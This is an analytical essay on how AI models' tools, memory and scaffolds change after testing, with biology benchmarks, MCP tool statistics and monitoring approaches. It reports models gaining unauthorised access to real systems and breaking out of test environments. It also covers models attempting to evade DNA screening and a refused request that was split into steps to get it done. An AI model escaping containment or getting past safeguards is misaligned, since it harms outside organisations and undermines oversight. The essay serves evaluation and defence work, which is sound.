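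The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. It gets better at exploiting software flaws as security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because other users object to its refusals, usually with good cause. Testing it more often might not solve this, because the assistant could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

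According to the essay, learning of this kind had not reached the most advanced models at scale as of January 2026 and was probably some way off. The essay's suggested remedies, which are also undeveloped, include limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, and a separation between the parts of a model that learn and the parts that keep it safe.

The essay treats memory as a separate and less serious matter, because the weights stay fixed and a developer can delete a harmful document. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference is real, but the essay goes too far when it says that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. Customers use a configuration, and stored memory already makes theirs different from the one the institute tested.

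### When did the model change?

| Change | What differs from the tested configuration | When it happens | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | How much the model can read at once | On one day | In products |
| Context management | What the model keeps during a task | When a developer switches it on | In products |
| Persistent memory | What the scaffold has saved from earlier tasks | Gradually, and separately for each user | In products |
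| Learning during deployment | The weights | Continuously | Proposed for frontier models |

A developer knows when it will enlarge a context window and can repeat its tests beforehand, but the effect may appear later, as users discover which examples to put in the extra space. When a memory feature launches, every user's memory is empty, and an evaluator who opens a new account tests that empty state. Regular users' agents soon start storing information, and the original assessment can gradually stop describing them. Six months later, one customer's agent may have stored only a preference for short emails, while another's has detailed notes on hundreds of attempts to break into test systems.

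Evaluators can avoid some of this waiting by filling the memory with the most useful material they can find and testing the model immediately. This works because a model with fixed weights benefits from a memory only by reading it or running programs saved in it. Evaluators still have to guess what an expert's agent would have learned in six months. Users can also share copies of stored notes and skills, so a novice could get in an afternoon what an expert's agent built up over six months.

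## What changes when a general model can run biological design tools?

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model or program that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological material. Each does a narrow job and needs a skilled user. A general model can write commands, prepare files and read research papers, so it might be able to do the skilled user's work. The tool and the model often come from different developers, and an assessment of either one alone may miss what they can do together.

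### What the tools do and why they need skill

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 3 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable the prediction is. Another tool, ProteinMPNN, proposes sequences that should fold into a given shape. Scientists have used such tools to develop antibiotics, vaccines and enzymes, but the tools could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

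Before design tools, biologists had to make and test large numbers of protein variants in the laboratory. The tools save much of that work but still require knowledge of the subject. The user has to choose a tool that suits the problem, put the input into a form it accepts, decide which parts of the protein to leave alone, and run the software. The tool then returns many candidates, and the user has to judge which are worth making. A beginner can make a mistake at any of these steps without noticing, because the software usually produces results even when the problem is badly specified.

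### ABLE: fifteen models and a protein design project

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, September 2026) reported how well 15 general models could run biological design tools, which the researchers call biological AI models, or BAIMs. The researchers belong to SecureBio, whose staff had also tested ChatGPT agent. Their benchmark follows a project to redesign a protein from a virus that infects people, and they keep the virus and the targeted property secret.

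One task is to plan the whole project, and eight more cover its steps. Each model attempted each task ten times, with web search and any software the step required. When a step depended on earlier ones, the model received the correct answers to those, so an early mistake could not affect later steps.

Seven models refused every task. Of the other eight, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with average scores across the eight steps of 0.82 and 0.81 out of 1. Grok 4 came next with 0.65. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open-weight models scored between 0.37 and 0.52. The share of perfect answers shows where the models had trouble:

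| Step | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Best open-weight model at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the protein's shape in a database | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Prepare the file | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Identify the parts that must not change | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Develop a design strategy | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Choose a design tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Run the tool and pick a design | 50% | 40% | 30% |
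| Choose a tool to check the designs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank finished designs | 60% | 90% | 30% |

The top two models always found the right software. They had the most trouble deciding what to change in the protein and what to leave alone, which takes biological judgment.

Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the eight success rates to estimate how often a model would complete the whole project. For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 2.7%. For every other model it gives zero, because each had at least one step on which it never got a perfect answer. But ten attempts are too few to establish that a rate is zero. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

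The 2.7% figure could be too low, because a real project may not need a perfect answer at every step, and because multiplying success rates can underestimate success on linked tasks, as Wan and colleagues found with software. It could also be too high, because the models received correct intermediate answers and worked on computers where the software was already running. A real user would have to install the software, and earlier mistakes would carry over into later steps.

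### Planning, and a comparison with specialists

Most of the models that attempted the planning task listed the main steps of the project well, and the best three scored between 0.88 and 0.92 for completeness. Eleven specialists, who had an hour and no AI assistance, averaged 0.55. But the models' plans lacked technical detail. On three of the seven details Cai and colleagues looked for, no model scored above 0.40.

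The prompts for the other tasks supplied such details. A novice who depended on a model's plan might not know enough to write those prompts, so a model's success on the separate steps is weak evidence that the novice could complete the project. The planning scores are also less reliable than the other scores, because Claude Sonnet 4 graded every plan, including its own.

The specialists also attempted two of the hands-on tasks. They averaged 0.70 at ranking finished designs, below Claude Sonnet 4 (0.90) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.92). At running the design tool they averaged 0.86, at least as good as any model. The seven with direct experience of such tools averaged 0.94 on that task, and the other four averaged 0.72. The difference suggests how much practice matters, but with only four people in one group it could easily be chance.

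Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before finishing a task or announced a plan without carrying it out. When Cai and colleagues excluded those attempts, the scores for running the design tool rose from 0.48 to 0.96 for Kimi and from 0.29 to 0.97 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average across all eight steps would rise from last place to third. Only three to five attempts on the tool task remained for each model, and those may have been the ones that happened to go well. Still, a few lines of software telling the model to continue might recover much of the difference, so the low scores are weak evidence that these models can't operate a design tool.

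### ABC-Bench: laboratory software and a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), also from SecureBio, tested eight models on three tasks that combine biology with programming. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it has to get a sequence past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The agents had programming tools and, for some tasks, web search and a robot simulator, but no biological AI models.

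For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or similar experience attempted the same tasks. They had at least two years of practice programming in Python. They could spend up to five hours on each task and could not use AI.

| Task | Experts' average | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 (eight models) |
| Evade screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) |
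| Program the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 (eight models) |

Every model with a usable score beat the median expert on each task, but the experts' scores probably understate what they could do in their own work. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated web tool instead of writing a program, and some experts lost marks through coding errors. The comparison therefore shows that the models are better at biology when it is done by writing code.

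The models did worst at evading screening. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a published method, which meant the models had to devise their own. That may be right, but three of the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, have no score because they refused the task every time. The weakness might look smaller if they had attempted it.

The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with an older model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a standard commercial kit and photographs of the robot's work surface. The model wrote the program, and when the robot's software reported an error, the assistant passed the error message back to the model. All three experiments produced the correct DNA.

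The model did better than it had in simulation, where it could have checked its work but did not always do so. In the laboratory, the assistant kept returning the errors until none remained. As with the Lean compiler, error messages helped a model finish work it had not got right the first time.

### What the refusals do and don't show

The seven models that refused all of ABLE were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, and GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2. Cai and colleagues attribute the refusals to content filtering. Like Astra's score of zero on RemoteExploitBench, the refusals are not evidence that a model such as GPT-5.2 can't use a protein design tool.

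Claude Opus 4 refused everything in ABLE, but it would probably have done fairly well if it had tried. In ABC-Bench, it scored 0.93 at programming the robot, while Claude Sonnet 4, one of ABLE's two best performers, scored 0.51. Programming a robot is a different skill from designing a protein, but the two overlap enough for the ABC-Bench scores to be relevant.

Refusal also depends on how someone words the request. Grok 4 refused to plan the ABLE project in all ten attempts but carried out nearly every step when asked for each one separately. A model may also refuse because it understands the subject. Liu and colleagues wrote the screening prompt to hide its purpose, but the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic recognised that purpose.

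Partial refusals cause a subtler problem because they can leave very little data to score. Both studies exclude refused attempts from the scores, which is fair. But GPT-OSS 120B refused 70% of its attempts at running the design tool, so its score of zero comes from only three attempts.

### Studies of people

A benchmark of agents does not measure how much a model helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices who had access to several models with novices who had only the internet. The study covered eight sets of in silico (computer-based) tasks, including ABC-Bench, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a scientific background did the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the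 longer computer tasks, each in only one condition.

The paper's main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, so the effect is large on either measure.

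On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet. On ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task, novices averaged 0.78 with models and 0.17 without. Most participants (89.6%) gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That figure may not apply to current products or typical users, because the models were from 2025 and some participants had experience testing language models.

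The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49, while novices using models averaged 0.25. The novices sometimes doubted a correct answer or did not know what to ask.

The models also made no clear difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 0.53 with them and 0.58 without. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the advantage of having a model, since nobody had to find the method. An error in the task instructions and some refusals by the models also make this result harder to interpret.

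In a laboratory trial of 153 people by Hong and colleagues (2026), 5.2% of those with access to models achieved the main outcome, against 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages correspond to about four and five people. Because so few succeeded, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore gives no evidence that models helped, but it cannot rule out that they more than doubled the success rate.

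### How all four results can be true

The studies measured different parts of the work. ABLE and ABC-Bench show that agents can do many of the computational steps, sometimes better than specialists, and Zhang and colleagues show that novices can gain some of that ability by talking to a model. Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the laboratory work. The weak step there may well be handling materials, and on-screen advice does little to fix that.

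The robot experiment is only a partial exception. It shows that a model can direct physical work when the procedure is standard, the kit comes with instructions, and someone has already set up the equipment. A person without that equipment still has to do the work by hand.

In the two human studies, the novices also had to ask the models useful questions, understand the answers and notice mistakes, and they did not make full use of the models' ability. A person has less to do when the model operates the design tool itself, so on the computer steps, the effect of connecting the tool might be closer to the agents' results than to the novices'. That would be a large change for a novice and a small one for a specialist who already knows the software.

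None of the four studies measured the effect of adding a design tool to a model that someone had already assessed. Cai and colleagues supplied the tools for every attempt at the steps that needed them. Liu and colleagues supplied no biological AI models. The human studies varied people's access to general models, not the models' access to tools. OpenAI changed ChatGPT agent's model and tools together, so that case doesn't isolate the effect of the tools either.

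A direct test would give comparable people the same tasks in four conditions. If *S* is the success rate in each, the effect of the combination is:

> interaction = S(model and tool) − S(model only) − S(tool only) + S(neither)

ABLE can't currently provide this comparison because its tool task checks that the model ran the right commands in ProteinMPNN. A model without ProteinMPNN would fail automatically, even if it found a good design another way. To make the comparison possible, the task would have to score only the design.

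### What Anthropic concluded about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in practice replace the rare experts needed for work on novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

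Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to give the help covered by CB-1 because it is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had cautiously treated the same way. It has similar safeguards, including filters that run while the model is answering. Anthropic has not proved that the model can give such help, and it wrote of Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. A new design tool would not change the decision, because Anthropic already assumes that the model has this ability.

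For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not substitute for scarce experts, but a new tool could make that conclusion false. Anthropic says that Opus performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across its tests, and that experts found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the threshold. Opus had trouble producing novel ideas. It sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on abstracts, and it made scientific errors that users outside the field didn't notice.

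When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged that model to be below CB-2 as well, but already called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 tests without the safeguards it adds to its products, which is necessary for claiming that a model can't do something. But it doesn't say in its summary whether the model had biological design tools. The omission matters because Anthropic does test protein design. Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 42.4% on a test of creating proteins that meet a description. They scored 49.3% and 48.0%, respectively, on a test of choosing which designs to try first in the laboratory. The summary doesn't list the software for these tests either.

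A design tool might raise the first score considerably if Mythos worked from its own knowledge, but would probably add less if it already had good tools. In a separate test on designing RNA, Anthropic gave Mythos a graphics processor and two hours of tool calls, so at least one of its tests allowed the model to run demanding software. That is still not the same as giving it the best available design tool and time to learn to use it.

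The weaknesses Anthropic lists suggest that a design tool alone would not take Opus 5.5 past CB-2. It can generate thousands of candidates, which may partly make up for a lack of ideas, but it can't read a paper properly or decide which project is worth pursuing. ABLE can't confirm this, because the models it tested did badly on the strategy step with web search but no design tool. Those models were also older, and newer ones may have different weaknesses.

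A design tool could matter more for Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Haiku 5.5 predicted some properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, but struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences. A specialised program might be able to do that step. Anthropic gives Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 narrower biology safeguards than Opus 5.5, partly because it judges them less able in this area. If a design tool removed much of that difference, the narrower safeguards would apply to a model with the tool that is more capable than the model Anthropic chose them for.

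### When someone else improves the tool

A developer that trains its general model further on biology at least knows it has made a new product. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a biology model that the company made by training GPT-5.5 further, with access limited to trusted organisations. OpenAI tested the new model's biological abilities but reported no results for other fields, where it considered the two models comparable.

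A university laboratory or another company can publish a better design tool without the general model's developer changing the model's weights, the product's features or the safeguards. Users may be able to use the new tool immediately if they can run programs, or if the model has a terminal and an internet connection. With web search, the model may even find the tool without help, including one that did not exist when the developer trained or tested the model. In ABLE, models searched the literature for current tools and consistently recommended suitable ones.

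ABLE's figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a new tool could work out which parts of a protein to preserve and which changes to try, raising Gemini 3 Pro's success at each of those two steps from 30% to 90%. The estimate for the whole project would rise from 2.7% to about 24%. A tool that only made the file easier to prepare would add nothing, because Gemini already prepared the file perfectly. But it might greatly help a weaker model or a person working alone, so the same tool can change one model's assessment without affecting another's.

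These figures cover only the computer steps. To avoid creating a hazard, Cai and colleagues made none of the proteins and instead scored the designs with prediction software. A tool could improve such scores without producing proteins that work better.

If a design tool produces better designs, it reduces the laboratory work needed to find one that works. Suppose that one design in 50 works and a team can test ten. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the team has about an 18% chance of finding at least one that works. If a better tool makes one design in five work, the chance rises to about 89%, although the team is no more skilled in the laboratory. A laboratory trial that gave people access only to general models would not reveal this effect, so its results could become out of date when design tools improve.

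## How would a developer notice that a model's affordances have changed?

A university laboratory that publishes a better protein design tool has no reason to notify every company whose model might run it. A developer can repeat its biology tests in response only if it learns that the tool exists and that people are connecting it to the model. Whether the developer learns this depends mostly on who made the change.

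### Who makes the change, and who has a record of it

Developers make some changes themselves, such as launching a browser or enlarging the context window. These changes appear in the company's product plans before customers get them, so its evaluators can test the new configuration first if somebody tells them in time. Published results may still leave the change out. For example, OpenAI's first scores for o3 on factual questions did not include web search.

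Customers and third parties also change a model's affordances. A customer might write a new scaffold, connect the model to a company database or install a tool that a third party has published. The customer's own code and settings hold the fullest record of these changes. The developer sees part of it if the customer uses the model through the developer's programming interface (API), because each request has to list the tools the model can use. If the model runs on the customer's own hardware, as open-weight models can, the developer sees none of it.

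Finally, a model can have access that nobody meant to give it, for example because someone set up a test machine incorrectly and left its internet connection open. No plan or release note mentions such a change, so a developer has to read the network logs and the transcripts of what the model did to notice it.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is now the dominant open standard for connecting models to outside software. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and any application that follows the standard can use it.

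Suppose a user asks an AI application to email a report:

1. The application asks each connected server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns the name of each tool and the inputs it needs, usually with a description.
3. The application passes this list to the model along with the user's request.
4. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, such as the address and the text of the email.
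5. The application sends these to the server, which sends the email and reports the result back to the model.

A developer that runs the model for its customers receives the tool list, the model's choice of tool and the result, but not the program behind the tool. The owner of the tool's server can replace that program with a much better one under the same name and description, and the developer could notice the change only from the results.

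The latest Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes it somewhat easier to track changes. Each tool list now carries a time limit, after which the application should no longer treat it as current (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification also sets standard labels for tracing a call from the application to the server and on to any other service the server contacts. But the trace goes to whoever operates the monitoring software, who may well be the customer rather than the model's developer.

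### How many tools there are, and how many can act

In September 2025, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 8,401 valid MCP projects in six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Three later studies counted individual tools as well as servers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covered public servers up to February 2026. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov sent requests to the servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. Tang, Chen and Xiao extracted tools from source code for *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which has the largest count.

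| Study | What it counted | Servers | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Public servers on GitHub and one marketplace | 19,388 | 177,436 |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Registry servers that returned a tool list | 4,838 | 98,291 |
| Tang and colleagues | Projects with source code, from 17 marketplaces | 124,267 | 1,328,233 |

The studies searched different places and applied different filters, so their figures can't be combined to measure growth. But Stein's own series shows an increase from about 4,900 tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

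Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, also classified what the tools do. About half let a model read or observe something, 13% helped it analyse or plan, and 36% were action tools. Action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending money. Weighted by downloads, their share rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The trend towards action is probably real, but the 65% is a rough figure. Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers. He counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular server with many action tools raises the share even if people mostly use it for reading. The data also leaves out remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

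The studies appear to disagree about what the tools are for. Stein put 67% in software and other IT work, while Tang and colleagues put 85% outside software development. At least part of the gap comes from their different categories. Tang and colleagues list infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence separately from software development, and Stein would count much of that as IT.

Public servers can also give early warning of a product launch. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024. According to Stein, Anthropic added its own calendar connector in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August. Anyone who installed the unofficial server could have given a model that affordance months before either company offered it.

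### What a developer could measure

A developer can watch its own traffic and what outsiders publish. Each of the obvious indicators has a gap:

| Indicator | What a change might mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New tool names in API traffic | Customers have connected something new | A better program behind an old name |
| Mix of tool calls | Customers are using the model for different work | What the model does with a general tool, such as a terminal |
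| Length of runs | A new scaffold keeps the model working for longer | A scaffold that makes the model more efficient |
| Fine-tuning jobs by subject | Customers are training the model in a new field | Training on open weights |
| Public benchmark entries | Outsiders have built a better scaffold | Scaffolds that nobody publishes |

A developer would do better to group tools by what they do and look for new groups than to set an alert for every new tool name, which would produce mostly false alarms. Tang and colleagues sorted tools by function and found that 98.5% had at least one alternative that did a comparable job. For example, eighteen tools, with names such as "send_via_gmail" and "gmail_send", all send an email through Gmail.

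Grouping tools is possible on a large scale but misses many of them. Tang and colleagues set aside about a fifth of their tools for lacking a usable description or list of inputs, and could not place some of the rest. They grouped 953,172 of the 1.33 million tools. In a sample of 200, 87% were in the right group, which means that the method correctly placed only about 62% of all the tools. Nearly a quarter of the groups contained a single tool. A tool that gives models a new ability would probably start in such a group, so a developer that waited for a group to become popular could notice the ability late.

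The overall mix of tool calls can hide a small but dangerous change. If calls to biological design tools doubled from 0.01% to 0.02% of all traffic, nobody would see it in a chart of reading and acting. Narrower counts are more useful. Stein, for instance, found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A developer could track attack software or protein design tools in the same way, and would have an advantage over Stein, who counted downloads, because it can count calls.

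Longer runs may be a sign that customers have found a way to keep the model on track, but such improvements don't always show up as longer runs. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens on ARC-AGI-3 with its better harness, and a user can split one long job into many short sessions.

A developer has a clear record of fine-tuning jobs when it runs the training. OpenAI already screens the training files and could also sort the jobs by subject, though this will be less informative as its self-serve platform closes. The number of jobs is less useful than their subjects, because even a tiny job can unlock a hidden ability.

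Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to watch benchmark entries, which are the only one of the five indicators that measures performance. The other four can show that something has changed, but the developer then has to test whether the model can do more. Most public benchmark entries concern tasks such as software repair, so they give little warning of new capabilities in biology.

All five indicators need a baseline. If the evaluators did not record which tools, time limits and scaffolds they used, nobody can tell later whether a customer's configuration is new.

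### Where the indicators fail

Many tools run on the customer's own machine. Of the 18,688 servers that Trofimov and Novikov found in the official registry on 27 July 2026, 9,454 had no internet address to query, because users install them as software packages. Another 4,318 failed to connect, and only 26% of the registered servers returned a list of tools. A developer can still see a local tool's name and results when the model uses it through the API, but cannot inspect the tool from outside.

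A developer who follows the registry can see that a server has a new version but not whether it has gained a tool. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 public version records in August 2026 and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

A developer also can't keep up by rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past. According to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), about 19% of registry entries changed within 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a tenth of the servers whose descriptions changed next. Around half of the description changes were on servers too new to have a history.

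Labels are unreliable as well. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are optional and nothing in the protocol enforces them. Trofimov and Novikov found that 26% of tools had no labels. Excluding one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools in their sample and labeled every one, the figure was 47%. Servers declared only 3.1% of tools destructive, but just 12.9% of tools had a meaningful entry for that label, so 3.1% is a poor estimate of how many can do damage.

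Even an accurate tool name may be too general to show what the tool is being used for. A tool that runs commands in a terminal could be sorting files or running ProteinMPNN, and the developer has to read the command to know which. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. As their share grows, developers can learn less from a list of tools about what models do. Stein adds that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start to build their own as needed.

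A developer cannot search traffic that it has not kept. If it has promised a customer that it will delete requests immediately, it cannot check those requests later to see who was already using a worrying new tool. It could count tool calls as they arrive and keep only the totals, but it would have to decide in advance what to count.

### What a record must contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs in order to judge an agent's behaviour after the event. Their example is an agent that emails a customer's private information to the wrong person. They write the auditor's verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each part depends on a different kind of evidence:

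- *s* is the action. A log that an agent queried a database is of little use without the query and the data that came back.
- *c* is the context, including failed attempts, retries and approvals. Without it, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a second attempt to get past a block.
- *ν* is whether the action complied with a stated policy.
- *r* is who or what was responsible, which may be a chain from a user through several agents to an outside service.
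- *σ* is the protection against tampering. The weakest records are ones that anyone can edit unnoticed, and the strongest carry digital signatures.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records include, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. The same reasoning applies to changes in affordances. Suppose a developer's rule is to repeat its tests whenever a model gets open internet access. The developer cannot tell from a log of a million tool calls, each with a name and a time, whether the model has gained that access unless the log also records what the network connection allowed.

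The framework covers what an agent did, but an inability claim is about what the model could do. If an agent has a dangerous tool and never uses it, there is no action to record. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" of six questions for agent developers to answer, but none of them covers which tools were available but unused. To notice a change in affordances, a developer would also need to log the full tool list and the permissions for each run.

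Keeping such records seems practical. Aegis, a program that checks and signs a record of each tool call before the call runs, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Some of the researchers who tested Aegis also built it, so independent results would be more convincing.

Gathering the records in one place is harder. When an agent uses services from several vendors, each may hold only some of the records, and Nian and colleagues list combining them as an unsolved problem. Aegis itself records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of requests that led to it.

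### When the evaluators were wrong about the access

In July 2026, Anthropic found that the machines used in some of its cybersecurity tests had been connected to the internet without its knowledge. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts described a simulation with no internet access. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environments, and neither company had been aware of the misunderstanding. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

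The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

So the evidence had been available for up to three months before anyone read it. In all four runs of one test, the model's written reasoning shows it eventually recognised the system as real. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs live, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The search was possible only because the company had kept the transcripts.

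Unintended access tends to raise scores, as undetected cheating does, so it usually does less harm to a claim that a model cannot do something than an unnoticed lack of access does. If evaluators believe that a model has a working browser but the browser is broken, the model may fail for that reason alone, and the evaluators will record an inability that customers' versions do not share.

### What Anthropic changed

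A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, both its own and its partners', and later resumed them with new measures. It also paused some of the riskier training environments for several weeks.

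One new measure is a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal tests and found other misconfigurations, beyond the July error, that models had used, though none of these had led to a breach of outside systems.

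Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real test. Prompts should give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies when someone has set up the machine incorrectly and the claim is false.

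These measures mainly detect access a model should not have, so a broken tool would not set off the classifier. But Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm in advance that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for ways around it. If evaluators run this check with the same tools the model will use, they may also find a broken browser before they mistake its effects for a lack of ability.

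## Can a model be tested now for tools it will get later?

A developer may not notice a new tool for months, so it would help if the assessment already allowed for one. Evaluators can test the model with the best tools that exist or are planned. They can also give it perfect help at a step that a future tool might make easier, or require its score to fall well below the threshold.

### Testing with the richest tools available

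Developers know their own product plans, so they can test many new configurations before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and on 29 September the company added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had presumably planned dots by the time it tested Astra, so a first round of tests could cover a product like this. If the product isn't finished, evaluators can give the model the access it will have, for example by installing the same software on a test machine.

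System cards now name the tools used in some dangerous-capability tests. Astra's card describes four tests for OpenAI's highest biological threshold. In one, the model had to predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria. It had standard DNA-analysis software, Python, and biological models from three families (ESM, Evo and Boltz). In another, it had Python and web search. OpenAI does not specify the tools for the other two.

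Both OpenAI and Anthropic, in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, used a test from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model has to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, will assemble correctly. The conditions differed so much that the scores can't be compared:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured examples to learn from | 5,000 | None for the test sequences |
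| Processor | Ordinary | High-end graphics processor |
| Internet | Web search | None |
| Protein model | Output from an ESM model | None, ready-made, or trained by Claude itself |
| Level that counts as notable | 0.600 | Better than a protein model used alone |
| Result | 0.528 | Above that level |

Anthropic's version is more useful for predicting the effect of a tool, because the same model did the same task with and without a protein model. Anthropic also scored a protein model alone, and random guessing, which would score 0.5, serves as the baseline with neither model. The test therefore has all four conditions needed to calculate the interaction between a model and a biological tool. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with its other models in each condition but does not calculate that interaction.

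Giving a model more tools can lower its test score. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and a published specialist model for each. On astronomy questions, the general model scored about 97% by itself, while the specialist scored 67%. Agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and their average score was 68.5%. An evaluator who tested only the configuration with the most tools would have underestimated the general model by 28 points. Evaluators should therefore also test configurations with fewer tools and report the best score.

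A model can also use good tools badly. Anthropic had its models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cites this weakness as a reason for judging Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on novel weapons. But a fairly small software change, such as a scaffold that limits the checking, might remove much of the difference and undermine that part of the judgment.

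Anthropic tested one such change on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working cyberattack in 16 stages. When Opus 5 stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying. The model's average rose only from 9.62 stages to 10.14.

Safety precautions also limit the tools a model can use in a test. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic asked its testing partners to keep test machines offline by default. Evaluators can copy software and databases onto an offline machine, but a customer's version of the model with internet access could find tools that the evaluators didn't think to include.

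### Giving the model perfect help

If a tool does not exist yet, evaluators can have an expert do the tool's job, or give the model the correct answer at the step where it would use the tool. Researchers already do this in harmless settings. *VisEscape* (2025), which tests models in virtual escape rooms, gave agents a hint about the next checkpoint after they had been stuck for 30 steps. Success rates rose significantly for every model.

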